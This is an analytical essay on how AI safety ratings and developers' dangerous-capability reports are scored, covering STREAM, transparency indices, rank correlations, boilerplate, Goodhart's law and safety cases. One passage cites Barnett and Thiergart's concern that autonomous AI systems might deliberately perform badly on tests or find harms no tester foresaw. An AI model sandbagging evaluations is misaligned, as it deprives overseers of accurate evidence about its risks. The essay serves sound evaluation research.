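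OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* says the company tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including extra training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". It doesn't specify which methods the company used on which biological test.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is much closer to the full standard. Meta gives each tested model's temperature, the standing instructions and the maximum answer length (65,536 tokens). It tried several sets of instructions and reported the best result in each area. On the text-only chemical and biological tests, its model did best with no standing instructions.

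This much detail gives critics something specific to dispute. For example, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But anyone can download this model, including experts.

The criteria on model versions and safeguards matter because two models with the same knowledge can behave very differently. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested several older models, including GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70 to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions and o1 with fewer than 15%.

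### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably overstate how good the industry's reporting was then.

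All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them independently compared each test with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, though only one did so for Gemini because time was short. The three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the results. They accept that other reasonable people could score some items differently.

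Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report. Another eight were met only in part, and the remaining seven were not met at all by any report.

These totals count a criterion as met if any company met it for any one of its tests. Like the imaginary company in SaferAI's ratings, the report they describe is hypothetical and combines the best of every company's work. Actual coverage of each test was much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic did so for at most 11 on any test, and Google DeepMind for at most 5, out of the 19 to 23 that applied.

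The seven unmet criteria include those on describing elicitation methods and providing a sample question. Anthropic, for example, used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which are very different abilities. One question with the pathogen's name blacked out would reveal little, and OpenAI had published redacted questions of this kind in 2024, though Anthropic may have feared that a sample would help an attacker or end up in training data.

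No company said which results would have raised its estimate of the risk, a gap that Stein-Perlman had also criticised. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine them into a verdict. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list of worrying results, published in advance, that the company could later depart from.

Three reports from one spring are weak evidence of how companies report now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Meta's account of its settings fits that. A much larger audit is less encouraging. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used software to check more than 100,000 published test results on all kinds of abilities, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. This yes/no measure is strict, because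 a result fails whether it lacks one setting or all of them. They also measured how much of the recommended documentation each benchmark had, and the median was 10.7%. Some of the missing information may exist in reports that the databases they used had not captured.

### What the middle level adds

A yes/no scale would have hidden the fact that companies met eight of the criteria only in part. If a yes had required only the minimum, the best practice in the three reports would have scored 16 out of 23, and readers might have thought that companies had already adopted most of the standard. If a yes had required the full standard, the score would have been 8.

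With half points, the score is 12. This number is less useful than the two counts behind it, because a report could also score 12 by fully meeting twelve criteria and missing eleven, or by fully meeting one and half-meeting all the others. The first would omit whole subjects, while the second would mention every subject but explain very little. Reed and colleagues present their results as a coloured grid, with a cell for each test and criterion, so readers can see which kind of report they have.

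A criterion with a middle level works much like two yes/no items on the same subject, one easy and one hard, but has the advantage that the subject still counts for only one point. In the Stanford index, partial credit would have recognised what Anthropic disclosed about basic model properties without giving those properties extra weight, as splitting the item would have.

But the middle level has the same all-or-nothing problem at a lower threshold. OpenAI's sentence about its elicitation methods tells readers slightly more than saying nothing would, yet it earned no credit, since the criterion is one of the seven that no report met even in part.

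McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion, so a report that earns half a point on any criterion falls short. They included the half-point level to recognise companies that try in good faith, and because incomplete information can still be useful.

### A tie at 59%

A report can contain a correct score and still mislead. In one of OpenAI's tests for o3, which came from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models had to work out what had gone wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI gave the number of questions (350), the format (multiple choice with one correct answer) and the average human score (40%). Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

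SecureBio later tested both models on the version of the test it recommends, in which a model must select every correct answer. On this version, o3 scored 44%, about a quarter higher than o1's 35%.

The harder form leaves much less room for guessing. On a question with five options, a guesser has a one in five chance of picking a single right answer, but there are 31 possible combinations of one or more options. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may have reached its ceiling, where more capable models no longer score higher. The two forms also used slightly different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

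STREAM requires developers to disclose and justify any departure from the test designer's recommended method. This requirement would not have helped here, because SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI had named the format, but readers could not have known how much the format mattered.

OpenAI handled another test better. It turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open questions and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs. Only one version of o3, with web access and without its trained refusals, matched or beat the scientists' median score of 42%.

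The format still matters when comparing virology test scores over time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the newer OpenAI model scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. The fairer comparison is probably with o3's 44%, because SecureBio describes its question-and-answer tests as requiring either all the correct answers or a written response. Compared with o3's 59%, the newer score looks like a decline.

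### Gemini's scores without the experts'

Stein-Perlman criticised Google DeepMind for not comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on its six multiple-choice tests with human scores. The report gave the scores of earlier Gemini models, but these showed only that the new model was somewhat better.

Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's scores with those of human experts from earlier publications. Gemini did better than the experts on three of the tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison shows that Gemini answers written questions about as well as a specialist or better. This doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, but if Google DeepMind had included the comparison, it would have had to explain why the model was not dangerous.

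The added scores for the virology test favour Gemini, because the experts took the harder form of the test and Gemini took the easier one. STREAM requires developers to disclose such differences between the human test and the model's, along with the number of experts, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. Experts who are rushed or badly paid may score poorly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

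The human scores were available in the original papers, but McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information outside the model report, because they want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

McCaslin and colleagues' rules on substitutes are more lenient. A developer that leaves out human experts can earn half a point on one criterion by giving the scores of earlier models, as Google DeepMind did. To earn the full point, the developer would have to explain what the comparison implies about the risk. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model looks acceptable next to the last while the general level of ability becomes dangerous. Meta's 2026 report has a similar weakness because it bases its conclusion on a comparison with three other open models.

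### What full marks would leave unknown

A report could get full marks even if the company had not run the right tests, because graders apply STREAM only to the tests that the report describes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks, either itself or through outsiders. A report that documented its biological tests excellently could therefore get full marks without giving any evidence about chemical weapons. A company could even raise its score by leaving out its worst-documented tests.

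Version 1 also covers very different shares of the companies' tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks make up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Version 1 gives Anthropic no credit for its trial of how much Claude helps people plan to acquire biological weapons, although the trial is closer to the real danger than a benchmark is. Epoch AI adds that models quickly get top scores on these benchmarks, and that it is unclear what high scores mean for the risk of an attack.

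Graders also have to trust the company. Some elements apply only if there is a problem to disclose, such as human experts who did not take the test seriously. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't tell when a company has left out such a problem. A company that hides a problem can therefore get the same score as one that had none.

A developer can describe a test candidly and still draw a conclusion that the test does not support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with the help of an AI model. The study is outside the scope of STREAM's first version, but the developer discloses much of what a critic would want to know. It explains why it excluded one further participant, notes that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and says that the results were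 not statistically significant. But it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", even though a study this small could easily miss a large effect.

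## Do the methods rank the same companies differently?

The rankings differ only in part. Five companies appear in all four of the main ratings. In the latest edition of each, Anthropic ranks first among the five and xAI last, but the order of the other three varies.

The table lists every company with scores from at least two of the ratings. The transparency scores come from Wan and colleagues, Stanford CRFM and Stanford HAI. The AI Safety Index scores, in grade points, come from the Future of Life Institute. The SaferAI percentages come from Stelling and colleagues, and the scores in the last column come from AI Lab Watch.

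| Company | Transparency Index, Dec 2025 | AI Safety Index, Dec 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, Dec 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | 39 | – | – | 18% | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 | 0.47 | – | 1% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
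| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | – | 0.33 | – | – |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | 18% | 3% |

### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same companies are. It is 1 if the order is identical, -1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual version, Spearman's, is

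1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks.

Eight companies are in both the transparency index and the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic ranks first in both. The two rankings differ by one place for Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, two for xAI and three for DeepSeek. The squared differences add up to 18, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79.

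The apparently strong agreement comes mostly from the top three companies, which are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2.

Eight companies are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.96. The correlation would be 0.93 without DeepSeek and 0.68 without Anthropic.

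For comparison, the correlation between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index is also 0.79, again for eight companies (with Z.ai in place of Mistral). Six of the seven reviewers in July were also on the December panel, and 35 of the 37 indicators were carried over. Some companies changed their practices between editions, but a company could also move several places with a small change in its score, because only 0.19 grade points separated fourth place from eighth in December.

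These are the correlations for each pair of ratings, using the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index:

| Ratings compared | Companies in both | Correlation | Correlation for the five companies in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index and AI Safety Index | 8 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Transparency Index and SaferAI | 6 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
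| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| AI Lab Watch and SaferAI | 6 | 0.81 | 0.7 |

The first correlation falls to 0.71 for seven companies with the December edition of the AI Safety Index, which came out in the same month as the transparency index. It is also 0.71 for six companies with the July 2025 edition, the closest to May and June 2025, when the companies and the index team prepared the transparency reports.

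The last column gives little reason to think that the type of scale determines the ranking. The transparency index uses yes/no items and AI Lab Watch uses percentages, yet they rank the five companies in the same order. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both use percentages but agree less. With only five companies, though, moving one by two places lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.7.

The lowest correlation in the table, 0.54, is especially sensitive to small changes in scores. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, and if the two had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.71. The AI Safety Index correlates highly with AI Lab Watch and SaferAI partly because it borrows from both.

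### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but 16 points lower in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each rating covers. SaferAI scores only the frameworks. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to work out how harm could occur and more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's has more hedged wording.

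The category scores in AI Lab Watch support this explanation. Risk assessment, where Google DeepMind got 29% and Meta 1%, accounts for 7.6 of the 16 points between the two companies when the difference is multiplied by the category's weight. Safety research accounts for another 3.9. Together, these two categories make up about 70% of the gap, and they mostly reward tests and published research, for which SaferAI gives no credit.

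The AI Safety Index reviewers also graded the two companies' frameworks separately. According to the Future of Life Institute, both frameworks got a D+ in July 2025, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind's got a C and Meta's a C-. Google DeepMind's overall lead was much larger in both editions, so most of it came from other domains. In December 2025, however, the institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework a full letter above Meta's (C+ and D+), although SaferAI scored the two almost equally that month. Differences in what the ratings cover therefore explain much of the disagreement over Meta, but probably not all of it.

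### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek scored 32 on transparency, just behind OpenAI's 35, but the AI Safety Index panel gave it an F and OpenAI a C. The topic scores published by Wan and colleagues show that the two companies earned their transparency points in very different ways:

| Topic | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | 44% | 0% |
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 0% |
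| Access to the model | 50% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Measures against risks in the model itself | 20% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% |
| Measures against risks in products built on the model | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek releases its model's weights and disclosed how long the final training run took and on what hardware. This is useful to researchers and engineers, but none of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is about training hardware or a model's architecture. DeepSeek got a D- in the index's Information Sharing domain.

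The last four topics in the table contain 22 of the transparency index's 100 indicators and are the closest to the subject of the AI Safety Index. On these 22, OpenAI earned 17 points, Anthropic 16, Google 11, Mistral 8 and Meta 7. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI earned 2 each. DeepSeek therefore no longer scores well when only safety-related disclosures count, even though the items are still yes/no.

However, the correlation with the July 2026 AI Safety Index falls from 0.79 to 0.71 because of Mistral, which now ranks above Meta but is last in that index. Mistral earned none of the five points on risks. Seven of its eight points are for monitoring after release and for measures in products built on its model, such as protections that other developers can use. The AI Safety Index reviewers looked for tests of dangerous abilities and a safety framework, and gave Mistral an F for both. An expert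 could reasonably value Mistral's disclosures without considering them a substitute for testing the model.

Without Mistral, the correlation on the 22 items is 0.93, compared with 0.75 on all 100. This calculation uses only seven companies, and the result depends on which topics one counts as safety-related.

### The missing companies

The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), are missing from the other three ratings. All correlations involving the transparency index are therefore based on companies that scored between 14 and 46.

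Adding IBM alone could change the correlation considerably. If the AI Safety Index panel had graded IBM in July 2026, the correlation for nine companies would have been 0.85 with IBM ranked first and 0.25 with IBM ranked last.

IBM's transparency score doesn't help much in guessing which is more likely. IBM earned 21 of the 22 safety-related points, more than any other company, but an expert panel might have graded it harshly because its risk results came from a single benchmark.

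### Differences in evidence and timing

The ratings also draw on different documents from different times. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the transparency scores, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its latest edition until June 3, 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The institute also used news reports, which the Stanford team excluded.

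The timing of the ratings matters most for Meta and xAI. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the model its transparency score is based on. Meta overtook xAI in the AI Safety Index between the December and July editions. Someone who compared the December transparency scores with only one of these editions could easily mistake a change in a company for a difference between methods.

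### What a fair comparison would require

To isolate the effect of the scale, graders would have to score the same reports on the same items twice, once with yes/no answers and once with grades. The published grades allow a crude version of this test. If each of the six domain grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index were converted to a yes/no item, with C- or better as a pass, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each pass five domains, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each pass one, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would pass none.

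No company overtakes another, but Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta loses its lead over the two Chinese companies. If every grade above an F counted as a pass, the only reversal would be Alibaba Cloud overtaking Z.ai, which had been ahead by 0.01 grade points. In this example, the coarser scale mostly produces ties. But the reviewers gave letter grades, and might have judged differently if asked for a yes or no.

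An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly assigning graders to a scale. For example, one group would answer yes or no to whether a report describes its elicitation methods in enough detail for another tester to repeat them, and another group would rate the level of detail from 0 to 4. No grader would score the same report on both scales, because the first score could influence the second.

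The experiment should also separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the question. A yes/no item on disclosure and a letter grade for adequacy differ in both scale and question, so researchers would need four versions of each item, with disclosure and adequacy each scored once as yes/no and once on a graded scale. All graders would read the same documents and would not see survey answers or news reports.

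Several graders would have to score each report in each version to show how much people disagree when they use the same scale. If the rankings from two groups using letter grades had a correlation of 0.8, the same correlation between letter-grade and yes/no rankings would be no evidence that the scale matters. The double scoring in the transparency index measures agreement between graders using the same scale, but only for yes/no items. Stelling and colleagues compare their ranking with those of AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index but do not rescore any company on another scale.

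The experiment would need many more than eight reports. With 75 independent reports, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.87. Only a few dozen companies develop prominent models, so researchers would have to include several reports from each. Reports from the same company tend to resemble each other, which would widen the interval.

Even then, the experiment would show only whether the two scales give different rankings. To find out which ranking is more accurate, researchers would need to check both against another source, such as the findings of reviewers with access to the companies' confidential records.

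## How can a report satisfy every item and still say little?

A developer could earn every point in a rating and still leave readers about as uncertain as before. Its report may consist of sentences that a careless company would also publish. The developer may stop writing about each item once it has written enough to earn the point. Or the answers may each be fine, but the report's conclusion may not follow from them.

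### Wording that anyone would publish

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a company's safety practices are adequate, and the company writes, "We take biological risks seriously and test our models before release." How much the reader learns from this statement depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a company with adequate practices would publish it divided by the probability that a company with inadequate practices would. The reader multiplies their prior odds that the company's practices are adequate by this ratio.

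Suppose 95% of adequate companies would publish a given sentence, and so would 90% of inadequate ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who started at even odds would now see about a 51% chance that the company is adequate. The sentence is *boilerplate*, wording that companies with good and bad practice would publish about equally often. Boilerplate can be true, like the description of a language model as capable of "text generation".

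Now suppose the company writes, "An outside laboratory tested the final model for four weeks with its safeguards off, and we attach its full report." If 60% of adequate companies and 10% of inadequate ones would publish this, the ratio is 6 and the chance of adequacy rises to 86%. This sentence is much better evidence than the first, even though many adequate companies would not publish it.

A long checklist doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a report contains twenty independent sentences as weak as the first one, their ratios multiply to about 2.95, which raises the reader's estimate to 75%. That is still lower than the 86% from the single strong sentence. Matching the strong sentence would take 34 weak ones.

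Assuming that the sentences are independent is also unrealistic. If one compliance team writes all twenty from the same template, a company that publishes one will publish the rest. The reader then learns no more from all twenty than from one, and the estimate stays at 51%. Real reports probably fall between this case and full independence.

If the items are independent, missing even one or two noticeably lowers the chance that a company is adequate. About 5% of adequate companies would omit a given sentence, compared with 10% of inadequate ones, so each omission halves the odds that a company is adequate. A company with 19 of the 20 sentences has a 58% chance of being adequate, and one with 18 has a 40% chance. Such a checklist is better for flagging possible problems than for confirming good practice.

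These percentages are invented. A rater would have to estimate the real ones, although researchers have measured how much boilerplate companies put in their filings about AI.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it doesn't directly change what anyone gains or loses. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are worth believing. In its example, a company called Rayco can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing.

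An AI developer is often in the second position, because it wants customers and regulators to think its models are safe whether they are or not. But the developer's interests can partly match theirs. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally wants to exaggerate only a little, because she would struggle in a job far beyond her ability. Rayco can then learn something from a rough claim, though not from a precise one. A developer whose customers would sue over a serious failure may have a similar reason not to exaggerate too much.

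The alternative to cheap talk is a *costly signal*. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Kurlat and Scheuer describe education in this model as "purely wasteful" but more costly for less productive workers, so employers can use it to identify the productive ones. The signal works because of this difference in cost, and expense alone is not enough. A 300-page report costs good and bad companies about the same to write, so its length reveals little. Letting outside testers publish whatever they find costs a company much more if it has something to hide.

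The theory may be too pessimistic about ordinary statements. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They also think listeners usually start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, which is a sensible way to read a model report. And some statements in safety documents now have legal consequences, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

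A statement that is good evidence today may become boilerplate once raters reward it. This is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose raters give a point for outside testing, and companies respond by hiring testers with little time or access. If 95% of adequate companies and 80% of inadequate ones can now claim the point, earning it raises the chance that a company is adequate to only 54%, compared with 86% for the original sentence.

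*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a checklist with seven safeguards against gaming, including checks by people who try to prove the researchers wrong. The paper concedes that well-resourced organisations may still produce "convincing but hollow compliance artefacts".

### Where to set the pass mark

The condition for earning a point also affects how much companies disclose. Suppose an item is worth 10 points, and a company can answer it at any depth from 0 (nothing) to 4 (enough for an expert to check the work). Answering takes staff time and invites criticism. Suppose this burden, measured in points, is 0.3 times the square of the depth for a company with good records of careful testing, and 1.2 times the square for one that would have to do much of the work first. Each company chooses the depth that leaves it with the most points after subtracting the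 burden.

If the pass mark is depth 1, both companies stop there, because going deeper would lose them points and earn nothing. If the pass mark is depth 3, the well-prepared company loses 2.7 points to earn 10. The unprepared one would lose 10.8, so it discloses nothing.

On a graded scale with 2.5 points per level, the well-prepared company goes to depth 4, where it keeps 5.2 points after costs, compared with 4.8 at depth 3. The unprepared company stops at depth 1, where it keeps 1.3 points, because it would keep only 0.2 at depth 2.

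The table adds two other rules, a yes/no item with a pass mark of 2 and a scale with one middle level, like STREAM's.

| Scoring rule | Well-prepared company | Unprepared company |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, pass at depth 1 | Depth 1, 10 points | Depth 1, 10 points |
| Yes/no, pass at depth 2 | Depth 2, 10 points | Depth 2, 10 points |
| Yes/no, pass at depth 3 | Depth 3, 10 points | Depth 0, 0 points |
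| Half the points at depth 1, all at depth 3 | Depth 3, 10 points | Depth 1, 5 points |
| Graded, 2.5 points per level | Depth 4, 10 points | Depth 1, 2.5 points |

With the loosest rule, readers can't tell the two companies apart, and the better one withholds details it could easily have supplied. Under the graded scale, the companies disclose the most in total, and readers can see the difference between them. But the unprepared company discloses more under a yes/no item with a pass mark of 2 than under the graded scale, so a rater who mainly wants to improve the worst reports could reasonably prefer the yes/no item. However, raters don't know how hard disclosure is for each company, and if they set the pass mark one level too high, the unprepared company gives up.

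Many real documents seem to be at about depth 1. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model reports on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and labelled each topic detailed, only mentioned or absent. About 65% of the reports addressed safety evaluation, but often only superficially.

The example also assumes that companies value every point equally, and Wan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, scored around the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, they treat the whole index as having a pass mark, and better wording on individual items may not lead them to disclose much more. But the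 five may have scored alike simply because they have similar secrets to protect.

### When padding pays

So far, the example has assumed that the graders can recognise depth. Suppose instead that they judge it by length and technical vocabulary, and that either company can fake one level of depth for 0.4 points.

The well-prepared company still discloses the first level honestly, because the burden of doing so is equivalent to only 0.3 points. The second real level would add a burden of 0.9, so the company pads from that level on. The unprepared company pads from the start, because even its first real level would carry a burden of 1.2. Both companies now get 10 points under every rule in the table, with real depths of 1 and 0, so the choice of scale no longer affects what readers learn.

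Padding helps a report satisfy some items more than others. Extra pages can't satisfy an item that requires the number of questions in a test, but they might well make a company's account of its security look "comprehensive".

Padding was common in British military safety documents, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Haddon-Cave, a judge who led an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force plane, found documents full of impenetrable detail. Their length often served to justify consultants' invoices and give the reports a "thud factor".

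Automated grading could make padding more tempting. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models grade each topic in a company's documents and the majority decides. Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80% in this system, among the highest, although it got only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index.

The two projects cover different topics and may have used different documents, so the gap doesn't prove that padding misled the software. But xAI also earned only 2 of the 22 safety-related points in the transparency index, which makes the high score surprising. The language models give full marks for "substantive, specific, and actionable information" and may count details an expert would consider irrelevant.

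### The missing argument

A developer's conclusion that its model is safe depends on a series of reasoning steps. Graders who score each item separately may never check whether each step supports the next.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual chain for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design test tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it fails, they infer that it is unlikely to be dangerous. This inference depends on three assumptions:

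- The list covers all the relevant dangers.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one.
- The testers' elicitation was good enough to bring out what the model can do.

A developer's report might name its main biological risk as a novice using the model to grow a known pathogen. The developer gives the model 200 questions about designing new proteins, reports a low score with a margin of error, and concludes that the risk is low. The report could earn points for naming a risk, describing a test, giving the result and stating a conclusion. But a novice who follows an existing recipe doesn't need to design proteins, so the model could fail this test and still be dangerous. No item covers whether the test measures the risk that the report names.

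Adding up points also misrepresents how strong a chain is. Suppose an expert thinks that each of the three assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The average is 80%, but the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. A developer that documents nine steps perfectly and leaves out the tenth would score 90%, even if the whole conclusion depends on the tenth.

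Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They are most doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no tester had considered, or deliberately do badly on a test. They want regulators to require developers to list and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. The review is essential because if raters gave a point just for having a list, companies could earn it with boilerplate about the limits of testing.

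Haddon-Cave's inquiry examined the loss of a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a written argument that it was safe to fly, which the manufacturers had produced for several hundred thousand pounds. They had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the plane. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

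Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Their writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which is similar to weighting every item in an index equally. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. The inquiry also drew on a warning by the safety researcher Tim Kelly about documents that present a "parade of detail" without making a convincing argument.

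A safety case is supposed to be an argument, but asking for one doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Sujan (2016) notes criticism that poor safety cases have encouraged a "tick-box" approach, and studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

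### Policies that stand in for practice

Companies can have impressive documents and poor practice without anyone intending to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because society expects them to. Having a research department or a safety programme makes an organisation look responsible and modern, which wins it support whether or not they achieve anything.

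The expected procedures often conflict with working efficiently. Organisations respond by *decoupling*, or letting daily work differ from the formal structure. They also avoid inspecting the work too closely, because an inspection might expose the gap, and rely instead on "confidence and good faith".

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so organisations had to work out what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. They created equal opportunity offices, complaint procedures and written policies, often without giving the new officials real authority. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that such structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and eventually in the courts.

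Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 to measure how the symbols related to court decisions. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had examined an employer's policy and found it adequate, examined it and found it inadequate, or treated its existence as evidence of fairness without real scrutiny, which Krieger and colleagues call *deference*.

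Employers benefited almost as much when a judge deferred to their policy as when a judge found it adequate. The statistical model controlled for the type of claim, the court and many features of the case. The coefficient for the employee's chance of winning at least part of the case was -1.10 for each policy a judge deferred to and -1.19 for each policy a judge examined and approved. These figures imply that one such policy would lower an employee's chance from 43%, the sample average, to about 20% if the judge deferred to it and 19% if the judge examined and approved it. Judges also deferred to almost twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

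In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a case that Krieger and colleagues describe, the employer had a written policy against harassment and a complaint procedure, which would satisfy many checklists. But an employee first had to complain to her immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and the policy offered no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, on the grounds that "any reasonable policy will do".

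The study shows only an association, which could have arisen because some judges decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole association. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also about as strong in a group of rulings in which the law forbade judges to draw conclusions in the employer's favour.

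Lawyers are paid to show judges when a policy doesn't work. Someone who looks up a company's score on a website has no such help, and might be even more inclined than a judge to take a policy's existence as a good sign.

Some formal structures do change outcomes. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers that were accountable for concrete goals and timetables increased the number of women and minorities in management, while common measures such as diversity training did little. This suggests that, for AI companies, an item on whether a named person must meet a measurable safety target would be more useful than one on whether the company has a safety team.

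### The case for minimal items

An item that almost every company can meet is still useful when one fails to meet it. Leaving out the sentence about taking biological risks seriously, for example, would lower a company's chance of being adequate from 50% to 33%. Readers rarely notice what a long report leaves out, so they need someone to check the report against a fixed list.

A fixed list also makes it easier to see when a company stops disclosing something. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 AI21 Labs estimated that training its model had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. In 2025 it gave no such figure for its new model. Probably few people would have noticed the omission if the list had no item on energy use.

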